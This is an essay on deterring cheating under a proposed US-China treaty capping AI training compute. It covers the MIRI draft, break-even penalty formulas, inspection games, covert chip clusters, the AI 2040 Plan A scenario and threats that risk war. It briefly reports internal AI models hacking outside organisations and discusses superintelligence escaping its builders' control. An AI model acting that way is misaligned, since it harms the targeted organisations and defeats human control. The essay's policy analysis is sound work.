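# Penalties for breaking an AI treaty: deterring cheating without causing a great-power war

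## What would an AI treaty forbid, and what would count as cheating?

The AI treaties that researchers have proposed are agreements between states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Supporters mostly want to stop or delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, because they fear that nobody could control it. Such a treaty would need penalties, since a party could gain a great deal by breaking the rules while the others kept them. As of December 2026 no state had signed one, so the evidence about AI penalties consists of drafts, models and arguments, along with the record of older weapons treaties.

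Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty, and American analysts conclude from satellite images and electricity use that a building in western China holds 5,000 AI chips that China never declared. The same problem would arise with the countries reversed. Washington could protest and ask for an inspection, which carries little risk, but the chips would keep running during the talks. It could cut off trade. It could also sabotage the building or bomb it, but bombing the territory of a nuclear-armed state might start a war. The analysts might also have mistaken ordinary servers for AI chips, or a company might have hidden the chips from Beijing too. If the response is mild, other governments will conclude that cheating brings little penalty. If it is very harsh, China's leaders may decide that they would lose less by fighting than by submitting. And the threat of a harsh response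 won't deter them from cheating if they don't believe Washington would carry it out.

### The limits in one draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds ASI with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the draft as an illustration and call its numbers best guesses.

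The draft's main limits apply to training, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers. They are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. A separate cap of 10^23 covers further training of existing models, because developers have openly released many of them and cannot recall them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would ban a run of that size.

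A second rule would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside declared and monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the same computing speed in chips of any make. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and file a register, which it would then update every 90 days.

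A cheat who stays within the hardware limit would need a long time to break the limit on computation. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them running at full speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The 5,000 chips in the building in western China, running at half their rated speed, would pass the 10^24 limit in under five days and do nearly eighty times the permitted amount in a year.

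Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic authorities would have to do much of the searching for smaller ones, alongside international inspectors, but those authorities answer to the government under suspicion. The draft treaty seems most vulnerable to cheating at sizes between 16 and 10,000 chips.

### Why count chips?

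Inspectors can check the amount of computation used to train a model, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer the more natural rule of limiting abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training the dangerous model may already exist. A number also leaves less to argue over than a word like "dangerous". Negotiators made a similar choice in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

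Chips are also easier to monitor than software because they are physical objects. They are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and the largest data centres can be identified by their size and power draw. Chip supply, unlike software, also depends on a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that most AI chips are Nvidia designs that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates on machines that only ASML makes.

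Counting chips becomes less effective over time because a given amount of computation achieves more every year. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold annually. Over five years it would fall by a factor of about 240, so a cluster too small to regulate in the treaty's first year could be dangerous by its sixth. Eventually the limit would have to cover home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research on much more efficient training methods, training spread across distant machines, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions regrettable and necessary. Research is much harder to police than chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

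### Who decides

Two bodies would run the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and keep the list of permitted methods. In an emergency, its director could tighten or loosen thresholds for thirty days. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body, set policy and approve each challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

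This arrangement reflects who has the power, and it is hard to imagine either country signing anything that gave it less. But on a plain reading, it lets each country rule on accusations against itself. China could refuse consent to an inspection of the building in western China, and the United States could do the same for one in Nevada. The draft compensates in part by having both powers use their own intelligence agencies for verification and by letting parties act on credible evidence, with the Council reviewing any cyber or military action. So in a dispute between the two founders, enforcement would probably depend on what each was willing to do to the other.

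The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. Accusers therefore do not have to prove a motive, which inspectors could not determine by examining chips. But the presumption also puts a company that carelessly exceeded the 10^24 limit in the same legal category as a government racing to build superintelligence, and a penalty that suits the government would be far too harsh for the company.

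### Four kinds of defection

Defection here means breaking the treaty, secretly or openly, or withdrawing from it to build what it forbids. It can take at least four forms, which call for different threats.

The plainest form of cheating is hidden compute, meaning AI chips or data centres that a state keeps outside the treaty's declarations and monitoring. A state could house chips in an undeclared building. More subtly, it could split a large cluster into sets of fifteen chips, or rotate chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. The draft forbids both, and it counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, work together on a task, or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second. Hidden compute depends on secrecy, but once someone finds it the proof is physical, because an accuser can photograph the building and count what is inside.

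Forbidden research is easier to hide than forbidden hardware. A small team looking for more efficient ways to train a model doesn't need a large building and may never use an illegal number of chips. But inspectors of mid-sized training runs would look for methods missing from the approved list, and an unfamiliar one would suggest secret research. Even then, an accusation about ideas is much harder to prove in public than one about hardware, so a government would find it harder to justify a severe penalty.

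In an open breakout, the state expels the inspectors and runs its declared chips as fast as it can. It relies on speed instead of secrecy, so what matters is breakout time, the time from the start of a violation to the point where its result can no longer be undone. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half speed, would pass the legal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours, so the ceiling itself would give very little warning. This is not an estimate of breakout time, because nobody knows how far above the ceiling ASI lies. Scher and colleagues concede the problem. If the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips anyway, to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and depends on strong verification and the will to enforce.

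Withdrawal is a difficult case because the draft permits it. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, cooperate with measures to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue ASI. If it cooperates, the other parties have little to fear, but if it obstructs those measures, they face something like a breakout that the state can defend with a legal argument. The drafters know the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then acquired the bomb.

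Secrecy protects hidden compute and forbidden research, so deterring them depends partly on the chance of getting caught. A state that breaks out openly or withdraws does not rely on secrecy, so better inspection would not stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this when they leave overt violations to export controls and enforcement. Secret research can also speed up a later breakout. A government that has quietly found a more efficient training method needs less time to break out, and the other parties would overestimate that time because they calculated it from the old methods.

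### The vocabulary of threats

A no-parking zone supplies most of the ideas that strategists use here.

Deterrence by punishment threatens a loss after the act, as a fine does, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a concrete bollard does. Trade sanctions on a state caught with hidden chips would be punishment. Scher and colleagues appeal to denial when they argue for gathering chips into a few known sites, where other states could disable them. A government that expects to lose its data centres before the work is finished has little reason to start. The difference matters more for ASI than for most weapons. If a government believes that superintelligence would let it withstand any later sanction, the threat of punishment will barely deter it, but denial still might.

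Compellence means using threats to make a state stop or undo something it has already begun. A resident does this when she gives a driver ten minutes to move a car blocking her driveway before she calls a tow truck. Washington is doing the same once it has found the building in western China, because by then deterrence has failed. Strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, because a deterred state can claim it never meant to act, while a compelled state has to back down publicly.

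Credibility is how far the target of a threat or promise believes that the other side will carry it out. Past some point, making a threat larger can weaken it, because the target stops believing it. If a council threatens drivers with a modest fine, some will worry, but if it threatens to crush their cars, none will, because they assume that the council would never do it.

The last term is assurance, which means pairing a threat with a promise not to punish a state that complies. Drivers have little reason to park legally if the tow truck also takes legally parked cars. Assurance gets less attention than threats do, but between the United States and China it may be scarcer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, records Beijing's complaint that American export controls on chips are an attempt to hold back Chinese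 development. A government that expects to be held back even if it complies has little to gain from complying.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States and China, which would have to lead such a treaty, were holding AI talks about much smaller matters. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that an earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, drifted into political and trade disputes after the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. The new dialogue held its first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides announced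 a further round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the announcement from the Chinese side.

MIRI's sketch of how the world might move towards a treaty includes a channel of this kind as an early step, well before any limits on training. It could one day let an accuser raise a suspicion privately. In mid-November, though, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

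Pressure for something stronger came from inside the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American laboratories, each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and both laboratories endorsed it. According to the Center for American Progress, both had paused training on their new models after the incidents but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually with China.

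Pacing is a looser idea than MIRI's ban, and the letter did not say how it would work. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes one version, in which the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. Cheating would then mean failing to slow or pause that work. That looks harder to prove than a surplus of chips, since the parties could dispute whether a warning sign had appeared.

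Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the American government's objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Wagman sees this as the central problem, because restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident that the other is holding back too. She would settle for making cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. Chinese state television published two conditions for talks. The first, which amounts to a request for assurance, is that Washington should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The second is that it should prove that its rules bind American companies as well.

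MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should remain an exchange of technical practice rather than aim at a treaty, because the two sides do not yet trust each other enough for anything more. Neither side would make its restraint conditional on the other's. Such an exchange would need no penalties, and each side would be free to stop whenever it liked.

Trump and Xi disagreed about regulating AI at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge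 of military AI*. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they had announced by then capped training runs or set penalties for them.

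## How large must the penalty be, given the chance of being caught?

A government tempted to break an AI treaty would weigh what it could gain and lose, and how likely each was. Economists have analysed crime this way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and the same calculation gives the smallest penalty that could deter a state.

### The break-even penalty

Let G be the gain from cheating successfully, p the chance that the other parties catch the cheat while the result can still be undone, and C the expected harm from the penalty if they do. All three are the tempted government's own estimates, so C must reflect its doubts about whether the penalty would be imposed. If a penalty would do Beijing harm equal to 4G, but Beijing sees only an even chance that Washington would impose it, C is 2G. Complying has a payoff of zero.

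Suppose the other parties take away the gain when they catch the cheat. Inspectors seal the building in western China, say, before its 5,000 chips finish their work. The cheat wins G with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pC on average. That falls below zero when

C > G(1 − p)/p

A cheat may instead keep the gain after exposure, because researchers can't unlearn a better training method. It then has G for certain and loses C with probability p, so the penalty has to satisfy

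C > G/p

| Chance of getting caught in time | Minimum penalty if exposure removes the gain | Minimum penalty if the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11G | 1.1G |
| 50% | G | 2G |
| 20% | 4G | 5G |

Suppose Chinese leaders valued a secret project at $100 billion, and inspectors would shut it down if they caught it. If the chance of catching it were 90%, the threat of a further loss of a little over $11 billion could deter the project. If the chance were only 20%, the threatened loss would have to exceed $400 billion.

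Taking away the gain always lowers the required penalty by G. When detection is likely, this cuts the penalty tenfold, from 1.1G to 0.11G. When detection is unlikely, it cuts the penalty by only a fifth, because the cheat is usually not caught and keeps the gain. Early detection and the power to shut a project down can therefore replace harsh penalties, and they work best together. This helps because a harsher penalty may be less credible and may raise the risk of war.

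The penalty also can't exceed M, the largest that the other parties could credibly threaten. Deterrence therefore requires p, the chance of being caught, to exceed G/(G + M), where G is the gain from cheating. A government that believed ASI was worth ten times M would comply only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 91 per cent.

The risk of false accusations raises the minimum penalty, so assuring states that they won't be punished if they comply helps deter cheating. Let f be the chance that the other parties wrongly punish a state that complies. The minimum penalty becomes G(1 − p)/(p − f). With p at 50 per cent, a one-in-ten risk of wrongful punishment raises the minimum from G to 1.25G. With p at 20 per cent, it doubles the minimum to 8G. If inspectors accuse innocent states as often as guilty ones, no penalty deters anybody, because complying is no safer than cheating.

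### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have found much the same with people. Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Severity does have some effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, estimated that the law cut felony arrests in that group by 17 to 20 per cent, a modest reduction for such long sentences.

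Part of the usual explanation is that many offenders are young, act on impulse and care little about the distant years of a long sentence. But under the inequality, certainty deters more than severity even if the cheat calculates carefully. Suppose p is 50 per cent and C equals G, so that cheating just breaks even. Raising the penalty by a tenth lowers the expected value of cheating to −0.05G. Raising the chance of detection by a tenth, to 55 per cent, lowers it twice as far, to −0.10G, because the cheat is both more likely to be punished and less likely to keep its gain. If the cheat keeps the gain whether or not it is caught, the two increases deter equally.

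The comparison with street crime is imperfect. A government has planning staff, and may take a distant penalty more seriously than a burglar does. It is also much harder to punish. Police who catch a burglar can normally arrest him, whereas states that catch a great power cheating may decide to do nothing. Deterring treaty violations therefore depends on the certainty of both detection and a response, and better satellites improve only detection.

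### Inspectors have choices too

The break-even formula treats the chance of being caught, p, as fixed, but inspectors choose where and when to look, and a cheat tries to anticipate them. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed one for arms control in 1962.

A simple version has one site, and each side makes one decision. A visit costs the inspector k and always exposes cheating in time to prevent damage. Undetected cheating does damage D, which is much larger than k. If the inspector always visited, the state would never cheat and the visits would waste money. But if the inspector then stopped visiting, the state would cheat. Whatever fixed choices the two sides made, one of them would want to switch, so in equilibrium both randomise. The inspector visits with probability G/(G + C), which makes the state indifferent between cheating and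 complying. The state cheats with probability k/D, which makes the inspector indifferent between visiting and not visiting.

Solving the break-even formula for the chance of inspection gives the inspector's odds: visit half the time if the penalty equals the gain from cheating, and one time in five if it is four times as large. More surprisingly, the state's odds of cheating don't depend on the penalty, as the political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 about police and criminals. When the penalty rises, inspectors can visit less often, and they cut back until cheating is as tempting as it was before. A heavier penalty therefore makes inspection cheaper but doesn't increase compliance.

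Michael Maschler described a solution in 1966. If the inspector can commit to a rate of visits in advance, and the state believes it, a rate slightly above G/(G + C) always makes complying the better choice. On this reasoning, an AI treaty would do better to fix its inspection rate and budget at the start than to leave them to be decided later.

Inspections under an AI treaty would sometimes miss cheating. If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, p must reach 50 per cent to deter it. But if a visit exposes cheating only 40 per cent of the time, p cannot get that high even if inspectors visit constantly. Under the MIRI draft, an accused founder could also veto the visit, and p would then depend entirely on the intelligence services.

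Dresher's game concerned a limited number of visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to cover two periods, and the cheat would gain as much from a successful violation as it would lose by being caught. If the cheat can predict when the visit will happen, it can violate in the other period. The inspector should therefore visit in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A visit held in reserve still deters cheating, which is a reason not to judge an inspectorate by how many of its visits it has used.

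### What can inspectors find?

No inspectors have yet had to detect cheating on an AI treaty, so every estimate of p, the chance of being caught, is a judgement. These estimates differ a good deal between declared data centres and hidden ones.

For declared sites, *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and whether they could after five years of serious effort. It found that states could not immediately verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after five years. These ratings used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms would improve quickly. Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could verify such rules by putting purpose-built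 monitoring hardware into data centres and adding a jointly verified data centre where the two sides could run checks without seeing each other's secrets. Without access to a rival's data centres, states can use satellites and spies to learn roughly how much it is investing in chips and power, but they cannot rely on learning in detail what its chips are computing.

According to MIRI, inspectors with access could start counting chips, examining them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. Remote checks on a chip's location need better tamper-proofing first. A treaty that came into force tomorrow would therefore have a fair chance of detecting that declared chips had gone missing, but a much lower chance of detecting forbidden work on declared chips. It would need its heaviest penalties in its first years, when the parties had the least experience of one another.

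Researchers are trying to close that gap by reading the physical traces of computation. Large training runs stand out because the chips exchange so much data, and patterns of power use differ between kinds of work. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a determined opponent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines one such trace, the electric current feeding the chip, but leaves open how stable the signal is over time and how often it would trigger alarms. Even if only one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, a monitor that checked 10,000 machines a day would produce one about every ten days.

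Company records could also help detect cheating. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how AI companies divide their computing between research and other work. They judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a joint Chinese and Western team, describe approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

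Hidden sites are harder to catch because inspectors have to know where to go. The building in western China is only half the size of one that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate. Sales records would help find such sites, but they would be incomplete. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China after years of American export controls, so neither government could be sure of starting from a full inventory of chips.

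How long the project takes matters as much as how well it is hidden. If intelligence services have a 5 per cent chance of finding a site in any month, a project that needs one year to succeed has a 46 per cent chance of being caught first, and a penalty of about 1.2G would deter it. If the project needs three years, the chance rises to 84 per cent and the penalty needed falls to 0.19G. If it needs ten, exposure is almost certain and the size of the penalty hardly matters. These figures are too optimistic, because they assume the same independent chance of detection every month, and a project that has survived its first year is probably one of the better hidden ones. Still, anything that slows a covert project helps deter it, even if inspectors get no better at searching.

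### Better algorithms shrink the cluster worth hiding

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a cheat then needs either fewer chips, which are harder to detect, or less time, which leaves fewer months to detect them.

Scher and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it grows about sixfold. At the threefold rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 after two years and 410 after five. At the sixfold rate, it would need about 2,800 after two years and 13 after five, which is fewer than the MIRI draft would let anyone keep at home without telling the inspectors.

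Evidence from Anthropic supports this. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. An intelligence analyst who made the same mistake about a foreign laboratory would look for a larger facility than the one doing the training.

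These rates come from a period of open competition, and a treaty would probably slow them. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips. The MIRI draft would restrict the research as well. Still, some decline in p looks hard to avoid. If p fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent over the life of a treaty, the minimum penalty would rise from 0.11G to 4G, a factor of 36. Penalties that were adequate at signing could therefore be far too light ten years later.

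### The covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, tries to estimate how a covert project would fare against a treaty. It is a year-by-year scenario by six forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. They call its central path, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

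Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the deal works without relying on trust. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of the buildings that house them, then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The forecasters think this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. A state that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them as aggressively as it could would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

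Other estimates from the same group differ a little because they measure different things. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and suggests an American one could divert about the same share. In the scenario's Chinese covert branch, the project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, hope for an audit error of about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of declared compute, misusing declared chips could divert more compute than hiding chips in secret buildings.

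The claim that a covert project would need more than ten years is a strong one, given that the scenario's unrestrained race reaches superintelligence about a year after the date of the deal. It assumes that progress depends mainly on compute, so that a project with a two-hundredth of the chips used for open research would progress very slowly even if it could read everything the open researchers published. The *Five counterintuitive insights* co-author estimates that 38 per cent of all progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if research were fully public, against 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy. Plan A accepts the leak in return for transparency and tries to make its own progress by adding chips, which can be guarded, unlike better algorithms. If algorithms matter more than Plan A assumes, a covert project would need less time. *Additional research for Plan A* says that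 members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and move fast enough at less than 10 per cent in this scenario, and infers that such a project would not be worth trying. That follows only if the state would lose enough by failing, because a one-in-ten chance of a very large prize is worth taking when failure brings no loss. By the inequality, a state facing those odds complies only if failure would lose it at least 0.11G, which is still a large loss if G is dominance over a rival superpower.

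The odds may also be worse for the inspectors than that. The *Five counterintuitive insights* co-author puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 per cent. That figure includes the chance that nobody tries. If the chance of an attempt were 50 per cent, an attempt would succeed about 40 per cent of the time, and the minimum penalty would be 0.67G. The same co-author thinks the deal is more likely to fail openly, with about a 50 per cent chance that it breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years.

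A reader of the project's blog objected that China gains from slowing the United States down, so it would benefit from signing the deal and cheating on it, whatever happened to its covert project. That gain is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because China would get the same American slowdown by complying. If exposure would end the deal, cheating also puts that slowdown at risk, so the penalty should include the value of losing it.

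Plan A's main penalty for a state caught cheating is what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its sites for long, but each could destroy them before withdrawing, and both would then rely on an agreed reserve of chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that American chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China.

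This penalty is flawed as a response to secret cheating because it destroys the declared chips but not the hidden ones. Unless somebody also finds and closes the covert site, the cheat keeps its gain, so the penalty has to exceed G/p rather than the smaller G(1 − p)/p. The hidden chips also become more valuable. If the two sides destroyed nine tenths of the world's AI chips, a secret half of one per cent would become about 5 per cent of what was left. The state that imposes the penalty also loses its own data centres, which must make it slower to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of the plan, complains that it describes in detail how each side would see and destroy the other's compute but has almost no procedures for making decisions.

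Plan A also makes the inspectors' task harder each year by building more chips. If they can account for all but 1 per cent of the world's compute, the unexplained remainder doubles whenever the total does. They would have to keep raising the share they can account for to hold a covert project below a fixed size. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues allowed five years of effort.

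### Does the danger of superintelligence remove the temptation?

All of this assumes that a state gains by cheating, which some supporters of a treaty doubt. If ASI would probably escape its builder's control, a state that secretly won the race would only be the first to suffer, and G would be zero or less.

Suppose a government thinks it would gain W from an ASI that it controlled and lose L if the ASI escaped control, and the chance of escape is x. Building ASI is then worth (1 − x)W − xL, which is negative once x exceeds W/(W + L). If the government thought L was ten times as large as W, it would hold back at any risk above 9 per cent. If it thought the two were equal, it would hold back only above 50 per cent.

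In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more fully that racing to build ASI is self-defeating under the assumptions usually used to justify it, namely that ASI would give its owner decisive power and that governments know this and act rationally. They reason that a state that expected its rival to gain decisive power might go to war to prevent it, and that haste makes loss of control more likely. They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below, chosen for illustration, give one state's payoff in each dilemma.

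| | The rival complies | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: comply | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cheat | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: comply | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: cheat | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns a state one point more than complying, whatever its rival does, so only an expected penalty of more than one point can deter cheating. In the trust dilemma, each state prefers to comply if the other does, and cheats only out of fear that the other is cheating. With these numbers, a state complies if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will. Inspection then helps mainly by reassuring each state that the other is complying. Penalties also help, since an expected penalty of half a point lowers the confidence required from 50 per cent to 25.

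Several recent writers take a similar view. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the competition to a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. In the essay, the stag stands for avoiding dangerous mistakes and gaining from commerce, a more modest goal than a ban on ASI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American and Chinese paths to advanced AI as a series of interactions instead of a single choice. That seems more realistic, because a state that catches its rival cheating one year can abandon its own restraint the next, and the prospect of this is itself a penalty.

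I expect the danger argument to work better against a bid for superintelligence than against smaller violations. Suppose negotiators set the cap where the benefits of slightly more powerful AI just balance the added danger to everyone. They would rightly ignore the advantage that more powerful AI gives one country over the other, because what one gains the other loses. But a country deciding alone would count that advantage. For a small violation, the other benefits and the danger roughly cancel out, so the advantage over its rival is a net gain. If both governments came to think AI was more dangerous, they would agree on a lower cap, but each would have the same incentive to go slightly over it.

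Governments may resist that temptation for other reasons. They sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, and a reputation for cheating hurts them in later negotiations. Leaders' views of the danger also matter, but even leaders who understand it may not hold back. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of four leading AI companies understand the risks and carry on anyway, perhaps because each thinks a rival would be worse. These executives are in an open race with no treaty to protect them, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would be in much the same position.

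Going slightly past the cap brings only a small gain, but it can require a large penalty because it is the violation inspectors are most likely to miss. Suppose the overshoot is worth $1 billion to a government, a hundredth of the value of the secret project imagined earlier, and inspectors would catch it one time in twenty. The minimum penalty is then $19 billion, more than the $11 billion that would deter the full project at a 90 per cent chance of detection. The minimum would fall to $1 billion if inspectors caught the overshoot half the time.

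## Why can a harsher penalty make war more likely?

The break-even calculation sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. If harsher penalties carried no risks of their own, negotiators who doubted their inspectors could threaten a penalty 100 times the gain from cheating, and a 1 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But a government may not believe such a large threat. A government that believes it but is caught cheating anyway may prefer war to accepting the penalty. The accusers will also punish some innocent states.

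### Threats too ruinous to carry out

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, announced a policy soon known as massive retaliation. The United States would deter local aggression by threatening to use nuclear weapons rather than by matching communist armies soldier for soldier. This cost less, but the threat was hard to believe. That spring the United States let the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, fall without using nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so a nuclear war over a blocked road into Berlin might have destroyed New York. The Kennedy administration turned to flexible response, a range of conventional and nuclear options that included some a president might actually choose. NATO adopted the same strategy in 1967.

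An AI treaty would face the same problem. If letting a violation pass would do the United States 10 units of harm, and bombing the building in western China would start a war that did it 1,000, Washington would not bomb. Beijing can work that out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter it. A threat to bomb fifty buildings is even less credible, because the war would be worse and the violation would matter no more to Washington.

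Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to believe that the other would try.

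A threat can lead to war even if nobody believes it. The cheating country ignores the threat and keeps cheating. The accuser then has to back down in public or follow through when it never wanted to, and some leaders would follow through.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a small violation. But it can credibly threaten a step after which war might start by accident or misjudgement, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 worked this way. Neither side wanted a war, but with American warships hunting Soviet submarines, a captain could have started one.

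With the numbers above, Washington would accept up to a 1 per cent risk of war to stop the violation, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. Suppose that finishing the project is worth 5 to Beijing, and that it would also lose 1,000 in a war. Beijing should then give way once the risk passes 0.5 per cent. Washington would therefore be willing to take a step that carries a 0.7 per cent risk, and that should be enough to make Beijing stop.

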